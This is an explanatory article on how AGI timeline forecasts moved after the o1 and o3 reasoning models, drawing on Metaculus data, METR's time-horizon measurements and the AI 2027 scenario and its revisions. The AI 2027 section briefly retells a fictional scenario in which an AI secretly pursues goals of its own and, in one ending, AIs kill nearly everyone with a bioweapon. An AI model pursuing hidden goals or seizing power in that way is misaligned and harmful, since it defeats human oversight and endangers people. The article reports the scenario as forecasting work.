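# How reasoning models changed forecasts of artificial general intelligence

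## AGI forecasts before and after o1 and o3

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for its arrival, and forecasts of the date, called timelines, range from a year or two away to the next century. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of a new kind of language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced a stronger successor, o3. Within weeks the heads of several AI companies were saying AGI was a few years away. During 2025 many forecasters changed their forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again.

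In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that expectations that AGI would arrive soon spread widely in the AI world after o1 and o3, which is the usual account of the first shift in forecasts. Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with risks from AI. This account can be checked against public predictions about AGI that the forecasting site Metaculus has collected since 2020. The median on its stricter AGI question moved earlier after o3, but by less than two years, and by July 2025 it was later than it had been before the o3 announcement.

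### What a forecast date leaves out

When people quote a single year from an AGI forecast, it is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The median doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. Two days after the o3 announcement, the median on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 1 January 2032. The same forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival before late July 2027 and a 25% chance of arrival after April 2043, including a 2.7% chance of arrival after 2199.

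The wording of a milestone can affect forecasts more than the evidence does. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports a 2023 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a combined median of 2047 for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks and 2116 for AI that outperforms humans at all occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except as an effect of phrasing.

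The Metaculus median combines the predictions of many volunteers and gives newer predictions more weight. As a rule of thumb, a question with *n* forecasters needs about √*n* new predictions before its median can shift substantially. The stricter AGI question had 1,437 forecasters in December 2024, so about 38 new predictions could shift its median even if most forecasters did not update theirs. The volunteers are also probably more interested in AI than most people.

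### How a reasoning model differs from a chatbot

To build the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, developers first trained a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. They then had people rate its answers and adjusted the model towards the answers raters preferred. The finished model began its reply immediately.

Reasoning models go through a further stage of training, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics exercise or code that must pass tests. The model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer. If the answer is right, the training procedure adjusts the model to make similar reasoning more likely. This is repeated over many problems. Before 2023 this hardly worked, because single steps were so unreliable that long chains went wrong, and there were almost no right answers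 to reinforce. The method is inefficient even when it works. Wiblin points out that a model may produce hundreds of pages of reasoning that yield only one piece of information, whether the final answer was correct.

The other change is inference scaling, which means spending more computation on each question to get better answers. OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as the model reasoned for up to 100 times longer than normal. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every question. In late 2024, outsiders could not easily tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

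The launch results for o1 and o3 were strong in areas where computers can check answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that are hard for most people without a doctorate in the field, GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing in 2023. o1 scored about 70%, roughly level with experts who have such doctorates, and o3 scored higher than they did. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, o3 scored 71.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best earlier score as 55.0%.

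Two other o3 results drew the most attention. ARC-AGI is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require the solver to infer a new rule from a few examples. Language models had been notoriously bad at it, and the best GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, announced that o3 had scored 75.7% within the contest's $10,000 limit on computing costs. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, which shows how much computation inference scaling could require for a gain of about twelve points. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," Chollet wrote, in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted the same day.

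The second result came from FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Earlier models, including o1, could solve almost none of them, but OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25%. About a quarter of the problems were close to the level of student olympiads, so the score alone did not show that o3 could match research mathematicians, but no earlier model had improved on the test by that much.

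These numbers also came out when optimism about AI progress was low. In mid-November 2024, Business Insider had run the headline "Those bold AGI predictions are suddenly looking stretched". Reasoning models gave developers something new to scale up. Wiblin recalls that many in the industry also hoped skills learned on checkable problems would carry over to messier work, much as training models to follow instructions had helped with nearly everything users asked for.

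### What Metaculus asks

Metaculus has two AGI questions, and neither uses quite the everyday meaning of the term. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) sets the lower bar. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the text of the stricter one. Each question requires a single system to meet all four of its conditions.

| Area | Weakly general AI | General AI |
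|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-only Turing test of the type behind the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge (working out what a pronoun refers to) | On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, 90% on average and at least 75% in every subject |
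| Mathematics or coding | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% on the APPS programming problems, with one attempt at each |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

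The system must also be unified. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes a unified system as one that can explain its own actions, which rules out four specialised programs in one package.

Reasoning training helps most with the mathematics and coding conditions, and somewhat with the knowledge test. Ånestrand (2025) reviewed the stricter list in *Forecasting AGI* on 4 February 2025. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, already scored 88.7% on MMLU, just short of the required average. GPT-4 had scored 22% on APPS, and Ånestrand guessed from o3's other coding results that o3 would exceed 50%. Robotics was not improving as fast as coding, and reasoning training does little to help a model assemble small car parts.

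The stricter question requires all of its conditions to be met, so its median depends partly on when forecasters expect robots to have enough manual dexterity. A forecaster could have been very impressed by o3 without changing that date. The conditions are also too easy in one respect. Ånestrand warned that a system might meet all four and still lack the independence to replace human workers, because none of them requires completing a long project.

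### The medians over time

Here are the values for the stricter question. The "middle half" runs from the date by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving to the date by which it has a 75% chance.

| Forecast made | Median | Middle half | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | October 2031 | | The Decoder |
| 22 December 2024, two days after o3 | 1 January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | Metaculus |
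| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | | Wiblin |
| 4 February 2025 | Mid-2030 | December 2026 to March 2039 | Ånestrand |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2033 | | *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | | Wiblin |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | | Longterm Wiki |
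| Mid to late 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | | Metaculus |

The median forecast on this question shows no sign that o1 brought the date forward. No value survives from the week o1 was released, but the median three months afterward was slightly later than it had been in July 2023. After o3, the median came forward by 21 months over a two-month period. That is a real change, but much smaller than an earlier one on the same question. According to The Decoder, the median dropped from mid-2057 to October 2031 in the year to July 2023, long before anyone outside OpenAI had used a reasoning model.

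o3 may not deserve all the credit for the 21 months either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results with its R1 model, and that was also the month of the most confident statements from company leaders. The question gained 62 forecasters between the two copies, so some of the change may come from newcomers and not from people who revised their view.

Between 22 December and 22 February, the early quartile of the forecast moved earlier by less than ten months, while the late quartile moved earlier by five years. Forecasters had mainly lowered the probability that AGI would take decades.

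The median then moved later. Wiblin finds a delay of roughly two and a half years between the start of 2025 and January 2026, but this comparison skips the low point in February 2025. Measured from that month, the delay was more than three and a half years. The shift also seems to have started before the second half of 2025, when Wiblin says the mood changed, because the median had already reached 2033 by July.

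The forecast date moved earlier again during 2026, and by early December it was eleven days later than the date forecast in February 2025. The December forecast put AGI, by this definition, a little over three years away, compared with five years in the February 2025 forecast.

The weaker question shows more movement around the two releases. The first value after o1 comes from a list of related forecasts beside another Metaculus question, Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?*

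| Forecast made | Median | Middle half | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | | The Decoder |
| Mid-September 2024, days after o1 | 13 April 2028 | | Haifisch |
| Mid to late November 2024 | 2 October 2027 | | Metaculus |
| Around the o3 announcement | 11 December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | Metaculus |
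| Mid to late 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | Metaculus |

In the fourteen months before o1, this date had moved more than two years later. It then moved about six months earlier in the autumn of 2024, and nearly ten months earlier again around the time of o3. We don't know the exact day of the last December value, so some of that drop may have come before o3 was announced. Still, one would expect a reasoning model to affect this question, since its criteria include a mathematics test and don't require a robot.

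### What company leaders and researchers said

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the clearest change. Benjamin Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes him describing AGI as "as soon as 10 years" away in autumn 2024 and "probably three to five years away" by January 2025. Hassabis defines AGI demandingly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Even if his interview answers were imprecise, he shortened his forecast by at least five years in a few months, far more than Metaculus forecasters did.

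In November 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the rate of progress continues". In January 2025 he said, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." Todd notes that this change of tone coincided with o3. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman's January statement is bolder, but he was expressing confidence about the method and gave no date.

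The record does not show that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shortened his forecast, although he is often listed with the other two. In January 2025 he was "more confident than I've ever been" that powerful capabilities, which he describes as a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, would arrive within two to three years. But a commenter under Todd's article pointed out that Amodei had also given two to three years in a 2023 podcast interview, for something that sounded much like AGI, so his implied date was now more than a year later. The commenter also thought the incentives of chief executives made their forecasts weak evidence. That is fair, but the same incentives existed in the autumn, so they cannot explain why Hassabis's forecast changed.

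People who follow AI safety research divided along similar lines. In one online discussion of the o3 announcement, a participant asked how others had changed their timelines. One replied that theirs hadn't changed, because they had already allowed for such progress when rumours of an OpenAI project called Q* came out. Another replied that o1 and o3 had made it likely that investors would pay for training systems costing $100 billion to $200 billion. In this participant's view, that brought AGI a few years closer in scenarios where AI would otherwise have stalled for years at systems costing about $30 billion, but changed little in scenarios where those smaller systems were enough. That reasoning would bring forward the late end of a forecast much more than the early end, as happened on Metaculus that winter.

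Wiblin says the new models excited him, but doesn't give the dates he expected for AGI before and after their release. Todd, writing in spring 2025, thought the company leaders were probably too optimistic but still took AGI by 2028 seriously, partly because the length of software task that AI could complete had been growing quickly. Todd defined AGI roughly as AI that matches people at most knowledge work. Todd's view had certainly changed since 2014, when AGI within five years had seemed very unlikely, but the change took place over a decade, and reasoning models were the latest part of it.

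AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) comes closest to a natural experiment, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. It asked people to predict AI scores for the end of 2025, including on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Forecasts made after the announcement were generally more bullish. However, the early and late respondents were different people, and they were predicting test scores a year ahead, not the arrival of AGI. Epoch AI also describes the respondents as a fairly junior group whose timelines were already relatively short.

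## METR's 2025 study of how long a task AI can complete

Todd's case for taking AGI by 2028 seriously relied partly on measurements by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues) reported that the best model tested had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 50 minutes. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The AI 2027 scenario, published the following month, used the trend to estimate when AI would automate coding. Later in 2025, METR added o3 to the study in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

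Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to track a long trend, because models soon get nearly everything right and scores on the old test can't be compared with scores on its replacement. METR instead measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, which works for both three-second questions and day-long projects. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This is different from how long the AI can work alone. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

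### From task times to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks. They took 97 from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour AI research tasks used in the AI Digest survey. The team wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four files. One nine-minute task is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

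The team added the very short tasks because models from before 2023 scored almost nothing on the longer ones. Its early trend therefore covered only two years, and the pace depended heavily on which models the team included. The doubling time was about six months for models from 2023 and 2024, but about three months for those from 2024 alone. With tasks lasting a few seconds, the team could measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the trend back to 2019.

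To time the longer tasks, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, with bonuses for finishing and for speed. METR's own staff did the shortest ones. The roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of a single very slow attempt. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time. On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours, and their average score became the pass mark.

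Each model then tried each task about eight times, using a simple program that let it run commands and see the results. The team marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so for each model they fitted an S-shaped logistic curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the human time for that task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and β that best match the model's record of passes and failures. A task from a family of *n* similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so that large families don't dominate the fit. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

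The same curve gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes and a β of 0.86 would have an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task and a 20% chance of completing one that takes about nine hours.

Finally, the team plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

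### A seven-month trend and a faster one

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes in the March 2025 version of the study, and o3 reached about 110 minutes in the later version. In the later version, the time horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The growth rate is more certain than any single model's time horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

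o3 was further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain, and growth seemed to have sped up from 2024. The evidence for this was thin. It rested on seven frontier models, and Kwa and colleagues said their confidence in the faster trend was low for that reason. Going by METR's scores, the seven were GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Four of these are reasoning models, counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. Without o3, the March version had only three.

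The fast growth also began before there were any reasoning models. The horizon roughly tripled in five months, from about nine minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 29 minutes for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both models answered immediately. o1 then reached 39 minutes in December. METR suggested that growth sped up because developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. It thought this might be a one-off gain, but was more likely to keep growth above the old rate.

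Forecasts depend heavily on which trend continues. METR's target was a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, which is roughly how long a new employee takes to start being useful. That is 91 times o3's horizon of 110 minutes, or about 6.5 doublings. Counting from o3's release in April 2025, AI would reach the target in early 2029 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in June 2027 if it doubles every four.

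A mistake about the starting point would matter less. If o3's true horizon were only 55 minutes, the forecast date would slip by one doubling time, which is seven months on the slower trend or four on the faster one. METR's own central estimate was mid-2029, but the faster trend, if it held, would bring that forward to 2027 or even late 2026. These dates are for an AI that can complete month-long software tasks half the time, which is well short of AGI.

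### How far the results apply to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program checks the answer, nobody else is involved, and few mistakes ruin the attempt. To measure the effect of this, the team scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. For tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But progress was no slower on the messier tasks. Among tasks under an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This result covers only mild messiness, because the average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8. The team estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

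The human testers were also new to the code they worked on. In a small trial on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. METR accepts this point in its running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a freelancer or new hire. If the gap between newcomers and insiders stays constant, it delays the forecast without changing the growth rate. For example, if insiders did every task ten times faster, reaching a horizon of one month of an insider's work would take 3.3 more doublings, which is about two years at seven months each and 13 months at four.

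Few employers would accept a 50% success rate. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%, but they have grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days. According to Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), AI reaches 80% success on tasks of a given length about 14 months after it reaches 50%.

Even the 80% figures may be too high. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's data, estimates that they are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty. This variation appears in METR's results, where GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR has not tried to measure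 99% reliability, which would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths.

Software is also only one kind of work. Replying to critics for METR (2026), one of the study's main authors wrote that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Even within AI research, coding is only part of the job, and doubling the horizon does not mean that AI does twice as much of the work. People still have to set the tasks, check the results and repair failures, which may become harder to untangle as tasks get longer. The author maintains that the study's main contribution was the growth rate, and that people often read too much precision into the horizon of a single model. That is a fair defence of the trend, but it does not show how much a longer horizon speeds up research. METR has since studied that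 question inside a company, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Longer tasks and faster growth

METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January. It had 228 tasks, and the number that took eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new tasks made the recent trend steeper. Time horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes.

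| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The frequently quoted four-month doubling time is the 131-day figure, which covers models since 2023. Counting only models since 2024 gives about three months. Other ways of measuring recent growth had given slower rates. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days during 2024 and 135 days during the first eight months of 2025.

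Some of the 2024 acceleration may come from the tasks themselves. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models moved through that easier range between early 2023 and late 2024.

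But the horizon kept growing quickly afterwards. According to the January 2026 estimates, it rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling every 3.7 months.

The human completion times are another possible source of error, since METR treated each one as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Individual horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

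It is less certain how the time horizon will grow in the future. An AI that could do every task people can do would have an infinite horizon, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential. The reanalysis that cast doubt on the 80% horizons also found that four different growth curves fit the existing data equally well but give different forecasts.

By early 2026 METR was running out of difficult tasks. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. No task was longer than 30 hours, and METR had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks. The estimates were now sensitive to small choices. In March METR (2026) showed that leaving out the publicly available tasks would lower the 12-hour estimate to about seven hours. METR had also just corrected a modelling error,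 which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next update on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task AI can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months.

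This allows a rough check on the two trends. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, a seven-month doubling time implied a horizon of about 10 hours by September 2026, and a four-month doubling time implied about 35 hours, close to a working week of about 40. The match with the faster trend is only approximate because the tasks have changed since 2025, but the slower trend is too low by a factor of four. Two more doublings would take the horizon from a working week to a working month.

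The update also tested work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of research that the original study left out, so a week-long horizon in software does not show that AI can do a week of a researcher's work.

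### How much of the speed-up came from reasoning

Epoch AI found a similar acceleration with a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI also tested METR's data for a change of pace and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. It notes that both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, but o1-preview came out in September 2024, five months after the change in the index.

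Epoch AI also reports that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This comparison overstates the effect of reasoning, because the 6-point average includes an earlier period of slow progress. The best score without reasoning rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, then by 10 points in the next 11 months, ending with GPT-4.5, so developers were clearly improving their models in other ways too.

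Comparing closely related models shows more clearly what reasoning training adds. DeepSeek built R1 by training the base model of its V3 system to reason, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3. Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model in July 2025, and the one that reasons at length scored 5.7 points higher. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gain was only about one point. At 14 points a year, the two larger gains each equal about five months of progress. A single gain of that size could not keep the index rising at the faster rate for two years. If reasoning explains the faster rate, most of the benefit must have come from developers scaling up and improving the training after o1.

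Epoch AI adds that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. The measures it used mostly cover programming and mathematics.

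## The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' later forecasts

In April 2025, a month after METR published its trend, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a story about where AI might lead. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which stands in for whichever American lab is ahead. OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up AI research, and by March 2027 it has automated coding. China steals one of its models, so the race tightens. Over the rest of the year the AI improves itself until it is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that it is working towards goals of its own, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to slow down. In one of the story's two endings, the race goes on, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the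 company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and ends up with AI that does what people want.

### What the scenario took from reasoning models

The scenario extends the training method behind o1 to much longer tasks. OpenBrain trains its Agent-2 model almost continuously, using reinforcement learning on video games, coding challenges and research tasks. Research is much harder to score automatically than games or code, so the scenario depends on the method continuing to work there.

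The scenario also depends on coding agents speeding up research. In early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so overall progress is only about a quarter faster. By January 2027, Agent-2 can triple the pace of algorithmic progress.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, arrived at the date in the title before reasoning models were released. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already about 2027 when the team wrote its first draft in early 2024, months before o1. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that developers had barely begun to train for those. In 2021 he had published a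 scenario that anticipated inference scaling and models that reason in writing, so o1 was roughly what he expected. By the time *AI 2027* came out, his median had moved to a somewhat later date.

Lifland's median forecast for AGI, by contrast, moved earlier, from the mid-2030s a year before publication to about 2031 at publication. He says that working with METR's trend was part of the reason.

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when AI would reach a milestone called the Superhuman Coder. This is an AI that does any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster, and efficiently enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050, and Jurkovic's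 was 2028. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a combined median of 2033.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler of the two methods in *Timelines Forecast* extrapolates METR's time horizon until it is long enough for a Superhuman Coder. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down.

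If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take

*T* (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10*T* (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 10*T*. With *T* at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

The forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon a Superhuman Coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was ten years, partly because Lifland wanted to allow for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and real jobs. Here is how long each curve takes to get there, before any other adjustment:

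| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 9.9 | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 months (April 2031) | 37 months (April 2028) |
| Infinite | Infinitely many | Never | 45 months (December 2028) |

Lifland's stricter requirement delays the milestone by more than two years if the doubling time stays constant, but by only eight months on the accelerating curve. Another eight months on that curve would be enough to meet any requirement, however strict.

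The model then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models in-house than they have released. It also assumes that AI speeds up AI research along the way, so even the "exponential" runs accelerate. Lifland's median from this method was August 2027.

Lifland put more weight on a second method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on METR's RE-Bench tasks and adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps between the benchmark and a real job. At the 2024 rate of progress, he allowed 18 months for longer tasks, six for working without automatic feedback, three for large codebases, about seven for cost and speed, and about nine in total for everything else. This method gave a median of December 2028. His own median was later than either method's because he expected the models to have left things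 out.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of the model and its code. The critique's main complaint is that the accelerating curve becomes infinite at a date that depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% figure, not on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a Superhuman Coder was still the middle of 2026.

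The median in that test did move, to 2035, because only some of the runs used the accelerating curve. So the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the early part of the forecast, which was the basis for the 2027 date, but not the whole forecast.

METR's data could not justify the choice of curve either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, and both matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The authors had also argued that long tasks need few extra skills once an AI can do fairly long ones. titotal was sceptical, since models have far more worked examples of short jobs to learn from than of year-long ones.

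The execution also had problems. The authors had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates they had chosen by judgement. A graph they had shared widely as the AI 2027 prediction did not come from the model. When titotal ran Jurkovic's version backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

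Lifland and Kokotajlo replied under the article. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, withdrew one of their arguments for the accelerating curve, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. But they still defended the curve, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, and that a forecast of AGI has to rely on judgement where data don't exist. They also said that even without built-in acceleration, Lifland's latest version gave more than a 10% chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027.

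Lifland also pointed out that anyone who starts the model at nanoseconds should lower the probability of acceleration at that point. That answers the Reddit example, but it doesn't help to choose between curves that fit the same data. Lifland more or less accepts this. In the interview with AXRP, he calls the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with the fact that people disagree wildly about the horizon needed to automate coding.

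The corrections mattered more than the authors first expected. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029 on the simpler method and from December 2028 to March 2030 on the other. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months on the simpler method. Treating the 10% figure as uncertain, which titotal thought essential, added only about one month. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic also reported a bug. In their example, AI should have multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.87 halfway to the Superhuman Coder, but the code multiplied it by 3.06. The bug made the median about nine months too early.

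### Two years of revisions

At the end of December 2025 the group replaced its old model with the AI Futures Model, whose forecast for the automation of coding was three to five years later. Most of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The group also modeled the time horizon as depending on the computing power and algorithms that go into AI, rather than on the date, because companies cannot keep increasing their spending and staff at the current rate.

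The milestone also changed from the Superhuman Coder to the Automated Coder, which is a somewhat lower bar. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep using for coding even if it had to give up all its human software engineers.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
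| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 | Probably during 2027 |

Lifland's move from 2030 to early 2032 is larger than it looks, since the second date is for the easier milestone.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the move in April. METR's new task set showed faster growth, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. That reduction is about 1.6 doublings, or at most six months at his new rate, so perhaps a third of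 his 18-month revision came from lowering the requirement.

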